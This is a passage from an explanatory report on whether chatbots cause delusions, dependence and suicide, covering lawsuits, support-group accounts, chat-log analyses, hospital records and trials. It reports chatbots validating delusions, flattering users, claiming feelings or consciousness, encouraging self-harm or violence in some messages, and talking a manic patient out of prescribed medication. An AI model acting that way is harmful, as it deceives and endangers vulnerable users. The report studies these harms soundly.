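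Independent testing would fill some of that gap without exposing real users' conversations. In a simulated-user test, a scripted or AI-played user in distress talks to the chatbot, and the tester grades the replies. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026, partly because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. But a test cannot show how many people had such a conversation or what happened to them afterward. Testers would also find it much harder to script Ruth's six weeks of growing suspicion than her last message.

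### Design rules and a duty of care

Some campaigners would start by holding companies responsible for the safety of their chatbots. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law from a US privacy group, would make a company accountable when its chatbot hurts someone, just as a manufacturer is accountable when its phone charger starts a fire. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors when designing, developing and operating chatbots. Companies would have to show they had done this by testing the product's safety for minors and publishing the results, and the courts would deal with failures. The group therefore supports a kind of public reporting, although test results describe the product rather than what happened to its users.

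Fraser and colleagues propose a broader duty for companion chatbot providers that would also cover adults. Providers would have to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests. They argue that these companies profit from the reliance of people with much less power, and that the law often imposes obligations on those in such a position. They want the duty to be open-ended because dependence builds up over a relationship, and a list of forbidden replies would miss it. They also expect companies to press for exact rules. They note that Britain first aimed for a broad duty of care for online platforms but ended up with fairly specific requirements that protect a company from liability if it meets them.

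Specific design rules have legal problems of their own, at least in the United States. The Young People's Alliance wanted Hawaii to prohibit techniques that foster emotional dependency in minors, such as simulated exclusivity or pressure to keep talking. Hawaii's attorney general had already advised legislators to delete a ban on "statements that simulate emotional dependence" because it was potentially vague and might infringe protected speech. EFF says that, for similar reasons, federal courts have largely blocked state laws that impose "age appropriate" design on websites. The attorney general raised no constitutional concern about the bill's annual reports. A law that requires companies to collect and disclose figures may be easier to defend than one that restricts what chatbots can say.

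A duty of care could also discourage monitoring. The duty covers foreseeable harm, and a company that has counted its users' crises will struggle to argue that it could not foresee the next one, so its lawyers might prefer that it not count them. Judging companies by what they should have known would reduce this incentive, and an explicit duty to monitor would reduce it further, so the two duties probably work better together than alone.

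### Liability in court and the case of Character.AI

Lawsuits require neither a new statute nor scanning everyone's conversations. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* sets out the main legal theories in chatbot cases: that the design was unreasonably dangerous, that the company failed to warn of known risks, that it was negligent, or that it deceptively marketed the product as safe. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reports that rulings in such cases could set standards before Congress does. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents. But Fraser and colleagues note that a victim or a bereaved family must bear the cost, delay and stress.

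Character.AI ran a companion app on which users talked to invented personas. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after a sustained romantic exchange with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that the chatbot had contributed to his death. Other families made similar claims about teenagers' suicides, and some alleged that the company's chatbots had encouraged teenagers to be violent towards their relatives.

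In May 2025, a federal judge let the Garcia case proceed despite an early constitutional challenge. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, celebrated the ruling in its newsletter *AI Preemption Takes Center Stage, AI Chatbots Under Fire* as a rejection of free-speech rights for chatbots, and said the case would go to trial. Instead, the parties settled in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death.

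The families sued to establish what had happened to their children, but the suits did more to change the rules for other children. Character.AI strengthened its safety policies while facing them, and Fraser and colleagues report that victims' parents and lawyers contributed to the chatbot laws in New York and California.

Liability deters a company only while it has something to lose, and a startup can run out of money before a case reaches a jury. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Bankruptcy generally halts lawsuits against a US company, and people with claims against it have to wait with its other creditors for a share of what is left. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Disney opened the bidding for a licence to Character.AI's technology at $20 million and was hiring much of its staff. The group expects the technology to remain in use.

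A chatbot company that fails may also leave behind an archive of its users' conversations, and EFF's warning about who might want such archives applies there. A monitoring law that made companies keep more conversations would make that archive larger, so the law should specify what happens to it if the company fails. Deleting everything would protect users but could destroy evidence that families and researchers need.

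## What reported cases and chat logs show

The Human Line Project, a Canadian support group, has an online form where people can describe harm they connect with a chatbot. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed the 237 responses submitted between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates, blanks and responses with too little detail, they had 95 accounts from users and 90 from other people, mostly close relatives and partners. The support group removed names and contact details before sharing the responses, so the researchers could not ask follow-up questions or check diagnoses.

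### What 185 people described

For each account, a pair of clinicians marked every feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent, and a third settled disagreements. They found delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts. Of those, 58 involved grandiose beliefs, 35 involved feelings of persecution, and 47 involved a belief that the AI was conscious. More than half of all the accounts described social isolation, a third described a broken relationship, and 17% described a lost job. Eleven mentioned suicidal thoughts, and four, all written by someone other than the user, described a death by suicide.

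In 50 of the 102 accounts involving delusions, the chatbot reportedly validated the person's beliefs. The clinicians had only the accounts to go on. The true share could be much higher, because relatives were not asked on their form what the chatbot had written, and many may never have seen the conversations. It could also be lower, since someone who blames a chatbot may remember it as more agreeable than it was.

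Relatives reported loss of insight (being unable to recognise one's beliefs as a sign of illness) more often than users did, by 38 percentage points. One plausible reason is that people who are sure they have awakened a conscious machine are unlikely to fill in a form about delusions. The relatives may also have been describing worse cases. The widest gap, 54 points, was in reports of isolation, which the relatives' form asked about directly.

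The forms also affected the study's figures on earlier illness. Overall, 32% of the accounts mentioned a previous psychiatric diagnosis, but this is almost certainly too low because the relatives' form didn't ask about one. Users who wrote for themselves mentioned a diagnosis in 52 of 95 accounts, compared with 8 of 90 accounts from relatives. The overall figure is therefore weak evidence that most of these people had been well.

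Agreement between the clinicians was modest. Before the third rater stepped in, each pair agreed about delusions in 71% of accounts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). They agreed completely about deaths by suicide. Kappa was only 0.35 for whether the account described the start of a new mental illness, so the study's figure of 45% for suspected new illness deserves little weight.

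Accounts like these can show that a pattern exists. Dozens of people described grandiose beliefs, a chatbot they thought was conscious, and a life that increasingly centered on it. Some of the resemblance may come from how people find the group. Michigan Public (2026) reports that James, one of the group's moderators, got in touch after reading a newspaper article about another member's experience, and people who have read the same article may come to describe their own experiences in similar terms. This is unlikely to explain the hospital admissions and lost jobs.

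The accounts cannot show how common the pattern is or what caused it. They leave out people who became delusional but never heard of the group, and people who chatted just as heavily and came to no harm. Morrin and colleagues acknowledge this and call their findings "preliminary signal detection". The head of the Human Line Project co-wrote the paper, and two other authors have OpenAI funding for separate research, so any bias could either overstate or understate the harm.

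### Inside the conversations

Chat logs show what the chatbot wrote. The 19 users in the study by Moore and colleagues had exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots in 4,761 conversations. The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient. They could not read every message, so they used one of Google's Gemini models to label them. For each code, the model scored how well a message matched on a scale from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. A message usually needed a score of 7 to count as a match, or 9 for the codes about harm.

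To check the model's labels, the researchers labeled 560 messages themselves. The model's labels matched their majority view 78% of the time. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.57, close to the researchers' 0.61 with one another. Agreement was much lower for some labels, and barely above chance for the one marking messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its own abilities, so findings based on that label are not very reliable.

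More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, a broad category that includes restating what the user has just said, as a good listener also does. More worryingly, 37.5% of chatbot messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One chatbot described a user's insight as the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The chatbots implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21% of their messages, and did so in all but one of the logs. One user began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

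When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. This doesn't show that the chatbot's declarations prolonged the conversation, because a user who was already in love might have kept talking anyway.

The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so the study has no comparison group and cannot show how often chatbots flatter people who remain well. Chatbots probably flatter these people often, which would make flattery alone a poor warning sign.

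Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of 81 as suicidal but only 82 of 133 as violent. Chatbots acknowledged the feelings of suicidal users in 66% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56%. They encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%, or roughly seven cases. They did worse with violent thoughts, discouraging them in 17% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged violence, a third and 17%, so encouragement was at least as common as discouragement. These percentages describe messages from a handful of very ill people, mostly talking to one older model, GPT-4o, and are not failure rates for chatbots in general. One of the 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

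### How a false belief may grow

According to Au Yeung and colleagues, most reported cases start with ordinary use and involve delusions, while hallucinations are rare. This is some reason to think the conversation shapes the belief, since a chatbot can supply ideas and arguments but not hallucinated voices. The example of Ruth, the invented user who came to think her colleagues were reading her messages, illustrates the likely steps.

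Ruth tells the chatbot that a colleague used a phrase she had typed to a friend the night before. The chatbot, inclined to agree, replies that this does sound odd and perhaps suggests how someone could have seen the message, giving her an explanation for a coincidence. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that such sycophancy does more damage when combined with hallucination, the tendency of language models to invent facts, and that both matter most when the user is vulnerable and chats a lot.

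By the second week, the conversation contains dozens of passages that treat the spying as real, half of them written by the chatbot, and each new reply builds on them. If Ruth opens a new chat for a fresh opinion, the chatbot may draw on its memory of the old ones and repeat the story. To her, this looks like a second adviser reaching the same conclusion.

A user might also ask the chatbot whether its claims are true, as Micky Small, a writer in Los Angeles, did. ChatGPT had told her that she had known her soulmate in 87 previous lives, and she was soon spending upwards of ten hours a day with it. In OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026), Small says that she had not prompted it to talk about past lives and that it kept saying its claims were true however often she asked. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes her going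 to a beach at sunset in April 2025 to meet a fellow writer, who never came. The chatbot's answer is not an independent check, because the model's input is full of the same story.

Friends could provide an independent check, but users tend to talk to them less. Ruth's sister would tell her that people often use the same phrases, but Ruth talks to her less because the chatbot is more sympathetic. In an earlier article, Morrin and colleagues argue that someone can deteriorate in this way through compulsive use, withdrawal from other people and disrupted sleep, even if the chatbot never produces an obviously unsafe reply.

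Lost sleep may turn an odd idea into an illness, since it can help bring on mania and psychosis, and chatbots are available all night. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes a 30-year-old man, on the autism spectrum but with no earlier psychiatric episodes, who exchanged more than 1,400 messages with a chatbot in 48 hours. He was severely short of sleep and went into hospital repeatedly with grandiose delusions. But early mania could also explain both the sleeplessness and the messages. Only 16% of the 185 accounts mentioned lost sleep, although the form relatives filled in did not ask about it.

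Each of these steps is plausible, and most appear in the logs and interviews. Nobody has observed the whole sequence under controlled conditions.

### Who influences whom

Even if all this is true, the chatbot may merely echo delusions that would have grown just as strong without it. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility with a statistical model. It used logs from 19 people, evidently the same 19 discussed above, so its results are a further analysis of the same evidence, not an independent source.

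The model works with a yes-or-no label for every message: does it endorse a delusion? Each message that does gives a push towards more delusion in later messages, and the push fades with every turn. For any new message, the model adds up what is left of the earlier pushes:

log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Log-odds express a probability on a scale where these influences can be added. One z measures the accumulated influence of the speaker's own earlier messages, and the other measures that of the other party's messages. Each z rises with a new delusional message and then shrinks by a fixed proportion per turn, while β sets how strongly it counts. There are four routes of influence because each of the two speakers can influence both themselves and the other.

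| Route | Strength (β) | Turns until half the push has faded | Typical effect on the odds of a delusional message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.5 times |
| User to the same user | 1.01 | 2.40 | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot to the same chatbot | 1.25 | 2.52 | 3.0 times |

A delusional message from the user strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but the effect is almost gone a couple of turns later. The chatbot's own earlier replies do the most to keep the delusion going. This fits how the software works, since the model receives those replies as input each time it responds. It also suggests that sycophancy is only part of the problem. A chatbot that stopped flattering Ruth might still continue the spying story because it had been telling it for weeks. Mehta and colleagues therefore want safety tests to examine whether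 a chatbot can recover after it has written something harmful.

To test the sceptic's view, the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model and fitted it again. The model then predicted the data clearly worse, which means the chatbot's messages helped predict what the user would write next, beyond what the user's own earlier messages could predict.

This is evidence against the pure echo theory, but it does not show cause. Suppose a user is becoming manic over an evening. Their messages grow stranger, the chatbot's replies follow, and the next messages are stranger still because the mania is getting worse. The model's estimate of the chatbot's influence could include some of that worsening. The labels are also rough. When the software marked a user's message as delusional, most human raters disagreed about a third of the time. The labels also describe what people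 typed, which may differ from what they believed.

### What doctors have written down

Medical records avoid some of the problems of a support group's website because the patients did not come forward to complain about a chatbot. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. His group later searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm and by eating disorders. Another 32 patients appeared to have used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or ease loneliness.

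Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" because the search could find only what staff had written down, and it surely missed some. The number of relevant notes rose over time, but he attributes part of the rise to staff becoming more aware of chatbots. He accepts that the study does not prove causation, but argues that enough is known to advise caution for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

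A larger American search found fewer cases. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, it found 28 whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use. Evidently, AI can become part of a person's delusions, as radio and television did, even if the person hasn't talked to a chatbot.

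Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher proportion than among patients who had used chatbots for everyday tasks such as finding recipes. But 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication in the past, and the reviewers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and triggered new symptoms in previously healthy people in only three. A chatbot's agreement may be most harmful early in a psychotic illness, when the person is still deciding what to believe.

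The 28 patients make up 0.013% of those who received mental health care, which Bergson and colleagues say "converges" with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The comparison doesn't work because OpenAI's figure is five times as large, covers a single week and includes people whose symptoms had nothing to do with ChatGPT. The Vanderbilt figure covers more than three years and includes only cases in which a clinician mentioned the chatbot. Neither figure measures how many users a chatbot has made ill. Morrin's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* describes a planned study that will search another large set of records, but it will also depend on clinicians' notes.

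### Individual patients

Published case reports cover far fewer people but in much more detail. The best known, *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), describes a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how language models work. She had depression, anxiety and ADHD, for which she took a stimulant, but had never been psychotic. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she asked ChatGPT whether her dead brother, a software engineer, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned her that it could not replace him. She kept pressing it during another sleepless night, and it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." A psychiatric hospital admitted her a few hours later.

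She recovered, stopped her antipsychotic, resumed the stimulant and went back to using ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep on a trip, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. This time the chatbot had done little to encourage her. Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs that it had helped form the first delusion, but they acknowledge that the relapse is evidence against this. Sleep loss and stimulants might have made her psychotic without the chatbot.

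*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine, and slept about five hours over six nights. ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, such as to get some sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also told him that his brain was "finally unboxed" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed. He refused it in the emergency department, citing the chatbot's advice as a reason. Shah and Morrin think the drugs he had taken are more likely than the chatbot to have caused his illness. But a chatbot that talks a manic patient out of treatment can harm him whatever caused the mania, and that harm is easier to establish from a transcript than the cause of his mania.

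Treatment can also fail in less obvious ways. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who had improved little after six weeks of treatment for a first psychotic episode, while he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. Other reports are harder to interpret. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot that suggested she had supernatural powers. But she also arrived at hospital with a fever, confusion and a week of total insomnia, which could indicate a physical illness.

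A case from Denmark is the hardest to explain without the chatbot. A man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use, became manic over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use. He came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs. His smartwatch showed that he had generally slept about eight hours a night. However, he was under strain from a master's thesis and serious illness in his family, and a first manic episode at that age is not unusual, so the chatbot may not have been the cause.

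He had told the emergency department that some of his ideas came from ChatGPT, but nobody followed it up. He kept using it on the ward, where it continued to confirm his beliefs. His psychiatrist learned how large a part it had played only months later, after the patient read a newspaper article about such cases and contacted the journalist. A hospital can miss a chatbot's role even when the patient mentions it, so the counts from Denmark and Tennessee are probably much too low.

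### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update the same month because it had made the model too sycophantic. The episode looks like a natural experiment, because if sycophancy makes people ill, more people should have fallen ill while the update was live.

Of the 185 accounts, 86 gave a date, and in most of those the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that this coincides with the update, but also that ChatGPT gained memory across chats in the same month as the update and that use was growing anyway. The website form also opened in August 2025, and people tend to report recent events, so a cluster in the preceding months would be likely regardless of what OpenAI did.

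The timing of the cases doesn't fit the update especially well either. OpenAI's leaders noticed the influx of strange emails in March, before the update's release, and new cases kept appearing for months after its withdrawal. GPT-4o itself stayed in use, and it may have been too agreeable even without the update. Bergson and colleagues found that 24 of their 28 cases entered the records after GPT-4o's original release in May 2024. But more than half of the period they searched came after that date, and so did much of the growth in chatbot use.

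OpenAI is in a much better position to settle the question. It could count complaints and conversations with signs of delusion, per million conversations, before the update, while it was live and after its withdrawal. If the rates rose when the update went live and fell when it was withdrawn, that would be stronger evidence of sycophancy's effect than anything in the 185 accounts, while unchanged rates would be evidence against an effect.

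## Whether chatbot use causes the harm

Without OpenAI's records, outsiders have to rely on surveys, trials and published cases, whose results could have several explanations. Chatbots may make some people ill, or people who are already ill or lonely may use them more. Both could be true, with distress and heavy use each increasing the other. Something else, such as a bereavement or a drug, could also cause both the illness and the late-night chatting. Any of these could explain Ruth's case. She first opened the chatbot because she couldn't sleep, and insomnia can be an early sign of psychosis.

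If chatbots cause the harm, people whom researchers assign to use them more should get worse, and people who give them up should improve. If ill people are simply drawn to chatbots, distress should come before heavy use, and taking the chatbot away should change little. A one-off survey showing that lonely people use chatbots more is consistent with both explanations.

### What the research consists of

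Most published research can't separate these explanations. Diel and colleagues sort the 119 articles in their scoping review into five categories.

| Category | Articles | Kinds of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General conceptual work | 32 | Argument and commentary, with no new data |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | Mostly tests of chatbots' replies to invented patients |
| Overreliance on chatbots for thinking | 15 | Interviews, surveys and correlations, plus three experiments |
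| Dependence | 36 | Mostly one-off surveys, with one study over time and one experiment |
| AI psychosis | 7 | Six conceptual papers and one test of chatbots' replies |

The best causal evidence comes from experiments suggesting that people do worse at a mental task after handing similar work to a chatbot, but this is the category of harm that matters least here. Tests of chatbots for mental health support show that they can write inappropriate or harmful replies. The tests don't measure how often real users receive such replies or what happens next, and some users presumably ignore bad advice.

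The seven articles on psychosis provide even less evidence. Six apply existing theories to cases in the news, and the seventh tested chatbots on invented conversations. The chat-log and hospital studies described earlier are better evidence, but they don't compare users with similar people who didn't use chatbots.

There is more research on dependence, but "dependence" covers several different things. Many of the scales adapt questions about smartphone or internet addiction, and nobody has checked these scales against a clinical diagnosis. The scale in *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* included fear of being replaced by AI. Students who scored high on the scale were, unexpectedly, less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, perhaps because it partly measured how busy they were with coursework.

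Diel and colleagues searched only for harm, and they warn readers not to conclude that the risks outweigh the benefits. They did not grade the quality of the studies. The raters' agreement on which articles to include was only moderate (kappa = 0.44), mainly because they differed over how much harm an article had to discuss. Another team might have selected a noticeably different set, particularly of conceptual papers.

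The review also appears to contradict itself. It says that its search found no randomised trial, but the one experiment in its dependence category is a randomised trial with 981 participants. The reviewers may not have counted it as a trial of harm because everyone in it used a chatbot.

### The trial of 981 people

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports this trial, which was run at MIT and OpenAI. Participants talked to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. The four outcomes were loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning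 excessive or compulsive use.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them is probably due to the assignment. The differences were small. People assigned to either of the two voices ended up less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to text. People assigned personal topics ended up lonelier but less dependent than people who could talk about anything.

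Even these results are less secure than they look, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for the time each person spent with the chatbot, which the assignment had affected. The text group averaged 4.35 minutes a day and the expressive-voice group 6.16. If the expressive voice harms people by keeping them talking, comparing people who spent equal time would hide that harm. It would also match unusually keen text users with more typical voice users, and the two may differ in other ways. Comparing the groups as assigned, without adjusting for time, would have avoided both problems.

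The result about heavy use is correlational, because people chose how much time to spend with the chatbot. Those who spent more time ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and saw less of other people. Fang and colleagues allowed for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and chatted more for that reason. Fang and colleagues write in one heading that daily use "impacts loneliness", but this analysis can't show that.

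Across the whole trial, people became slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so these changes could be due to holidays or the time of year, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. The trial also can't show what very heavy use does, because its participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user about 28, while Micky Small was spending more than ten hours a day.

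### Which comes first

A cause has to come before its effect, so it helps to follow people over time. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents, with an average age of 13, in the spring and autumn terms of 2022. They used what statisticians call a cross-lagged model, which consists of two equations:

autumn dependence = a × spring dependence + b × spring depression

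autumn depression = c × spring depression + d × spring dependence

The model also allows for age, gender and family status. The number b shows whether, among children who were equally dependent on AI in the spring, the more depressed ones became more dependent by the autumn. The number d shows whether, among equally depressed children, the more dependent ones became more depressed. Huang and colleagues found that b was 0.104, while d was 0.018, which is too small to distinguish from zero. For anxiety, b was 0.078 and d was 0.018.

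These results suggest that the link between dependence and depression came largely from unhappy children turning to AI. A single survey would have found only that dependent children were more depressed, which looks like evidence that AI was depressing them. The children's reasons for using AI also fit this explanation. Using it to escape problems or feel less alone helped explain the link between distress and later dependence, while using it for fun or information did not. If chatbots attract distressed people in this way, a company's count of distressed users will include some who were distressed before they started using its chatbot.

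The study is weak evidence about today's chatbots. Its definition of AI included social robots and voice assistants such as Siri, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of November 2022. The questionnaire, as quoted in the paper, names ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot, but neither was available to the public that spring, so either the dates or the quoted wording must be wrong. An average close to zero could also hide a few children who became much worse. Still, this is the only study in the scoping review's dependence category that followed people over time.

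Evidence from adults is less consistent. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured emotional isolation with a single question, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn think chatbot use and loneliness may each increase the other. However, the evidence that chatbot use increases loneliness comes from one survey question, and they urge caution because the analysis was exploratory.

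*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year. Heavy use at the start had no direct link with well-being a year later, after allowing for earlier well-being and later use. People who kept up heavy use reported lower well-being, and in the statistical model, spending less time with other people accounted for most of this link. But the researchers measured later use, time with others and later well-being in the same survey, so people who felt low might have stayed at home and chatted more as a result. Only 439 of the 1,182 people completed the second survey, and those with lower well-being at the start were more likely to do so.

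### Changing the chatbot or taking it away

Experiments avoid much of this uncertainty because the researcher decides which chatbot each person uses. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal workings of Meta's Llama model to create five versions whose tone ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one version each for short conversations every weekday for four weeks.

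The warmer versions made people more attached. Participants felt sadder when conversations ended and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues treat coming to want the chatbot more while liking it less as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one extra person developed this pattern for every 23 who had a warmer version instead of a colder one. The figure was one in 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics instead of politics. This is fairly good evidence that a chatbot's design can cause some of what people mean by emotional dependence.

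After a month, the warmer versions had made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being, so this is not evidence that they made people ill. People assigned to emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ). But a comparison with another group, who had talked to the chatbot only once, suggests that talking about politics had helped and that talking about emotional topics had made no difference. That comparison is weak evidence because it was not randomised.

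In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of common AI services. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the shorter one, and a difference remained among participants who returned for a survey two weeks later. Participants on the longer break also saw more people in person. Their emotional state and wider well-being did not change significantly.

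Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks rather than as a substitute friend. Some said that during the break they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. Asking one's mother about a recipe, for example, can lead to a longer conversation. The experiment suggests that even ordinary use does slight social harm.

But participants knew which group they were in, and those in the 14-day group could earn $80 for staying off AI, compared with $5.71 in the one-day group. About 26% of the one-day group had dropped out by the end, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. People who used ChatGPT for more time each day gained no more from the break than lighter users, which doesn't fit well with the idea that more use does more harm. Since everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, the sample probably left out the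 people who would find it hardest to stop.

### Evidence that chatbots help

A product can harm some users and help many more, so its overall effect depends on its benefits as well as its harms. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) found signs in reviews of companion apps that the apps relieve loneliness. In a subsequent experiment, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. De Freitas told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that chatbots aimed at the loneliest groups, including older people and young men, would need careful instructions and perhaps regulation.

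Relief after a conversation doesn't necessarily last. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer versions improved people's mood immediately after a chat, but the benefit shrank over the month and did not lead to better mental health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises another trial, in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

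People's own accounts can also differ from other signs of how they are doing. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes a study in which users of AI companions said they felt validated and rehearsed social situations, but an analysis of their social media posts found more expressions of distress. The analysis was not a randomised experiment, and people may start using a companion when their lives are already getting worse.

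Diel and colleagues note that early meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, show promise for chatbots as clinical tools. Those studies typically involve clinical supervision, chatbots built for mental health or extra safeguards, whereas the worst reported harms mostly involve people using general-purpose chatbots by themselves. Good results from a supervised programme therefore don't show that ChatGPT is safe for someone in a crisis, and a death after months of talking to ChatGPT is weak evidence about a therapy chatbot supervised by a clinician. Patients do seem to find general-purpose chatbots useful in some ways. In Diel and colleagues' survey of German psychotherapy outpatients, those who had used chatbots for their mental health generally rated them well, although most who had turned to one in a crisis found it unhelpful.

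### How many cases would happen anyway

Suicide and psychosis are too rare for any of these trials to detect an effect on them. But among a billion people, many cases would occur even if chatbots had no effect.

The World Health Organization puts the worldwide suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. A 2019 analysis of international studies found about 27 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. For a billion users, that gives:

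1,000,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 90,000 suicides a year

1,000,000,000 × 27 ÷ 100,000 = 270,000 first cases of psychosis a year

That is nearly 250 deaths and 740 new cases of psychosis every day. Many of these people would have used a chatbot in the week before, and some would have told it how they felt. Their chat logs would be painful to read even if the chatbot had played no part in what happened.

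JCOTS counted five wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI as of November 2025. That number doesn't help determine whether the deaths would have happened anyway or are the few known cases among thousands that chatbots caused. A transcript may still show that a chatbot behaved dangerously in a particular case.

A complete count of deaths would not show whether chatbots cause suicides either. If 90,000 of the billion users would otherwise die by suicide each year, a 5% increase in risk from chatbots would raise the total to 94,500, and a 5% decrease would lower it to 85,500. Nobody knows the expected number precisely enough to detect a difference of 4,500. At the US suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000, for example, the expected number would be 140,000. Chatbots could also cause 5,000 deaths and prevent 5,000 others without changing the total.

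Comparing users with non-users can also mislead if people already at risk are more likely to use chatbots. In a hypothetical population, one person in 20 is severely depressed and has 20 times everyone else's risk of suicide. If 60% of the depressed people use chatbots, compared with 30% of everyone else, depressed people will make up 9.5% of users but only 2.9% of non-users. Users would then die by suicide at 1.8 times the rate of non-users, even if chatbots had no effect.

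Randomisation would solve this problem, but the trial would have to be very large. Among 981 people followed for 28 days, the expected number of first cases of psychosis is 0.02, so it would take about 50 such trials to see one. If chatbots doubled the risk of a first psychosis over a year, a trial would need roughly 87,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, by the standard formula. To detect a doubling of the suicide rate, it would need about 260,000 in each.

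### Studies that could settle it

Only the companies have users on that scale, and they often release a new model to some people before others. If a company chose the early group at random, it could estimate the new model's effect by subtraction:

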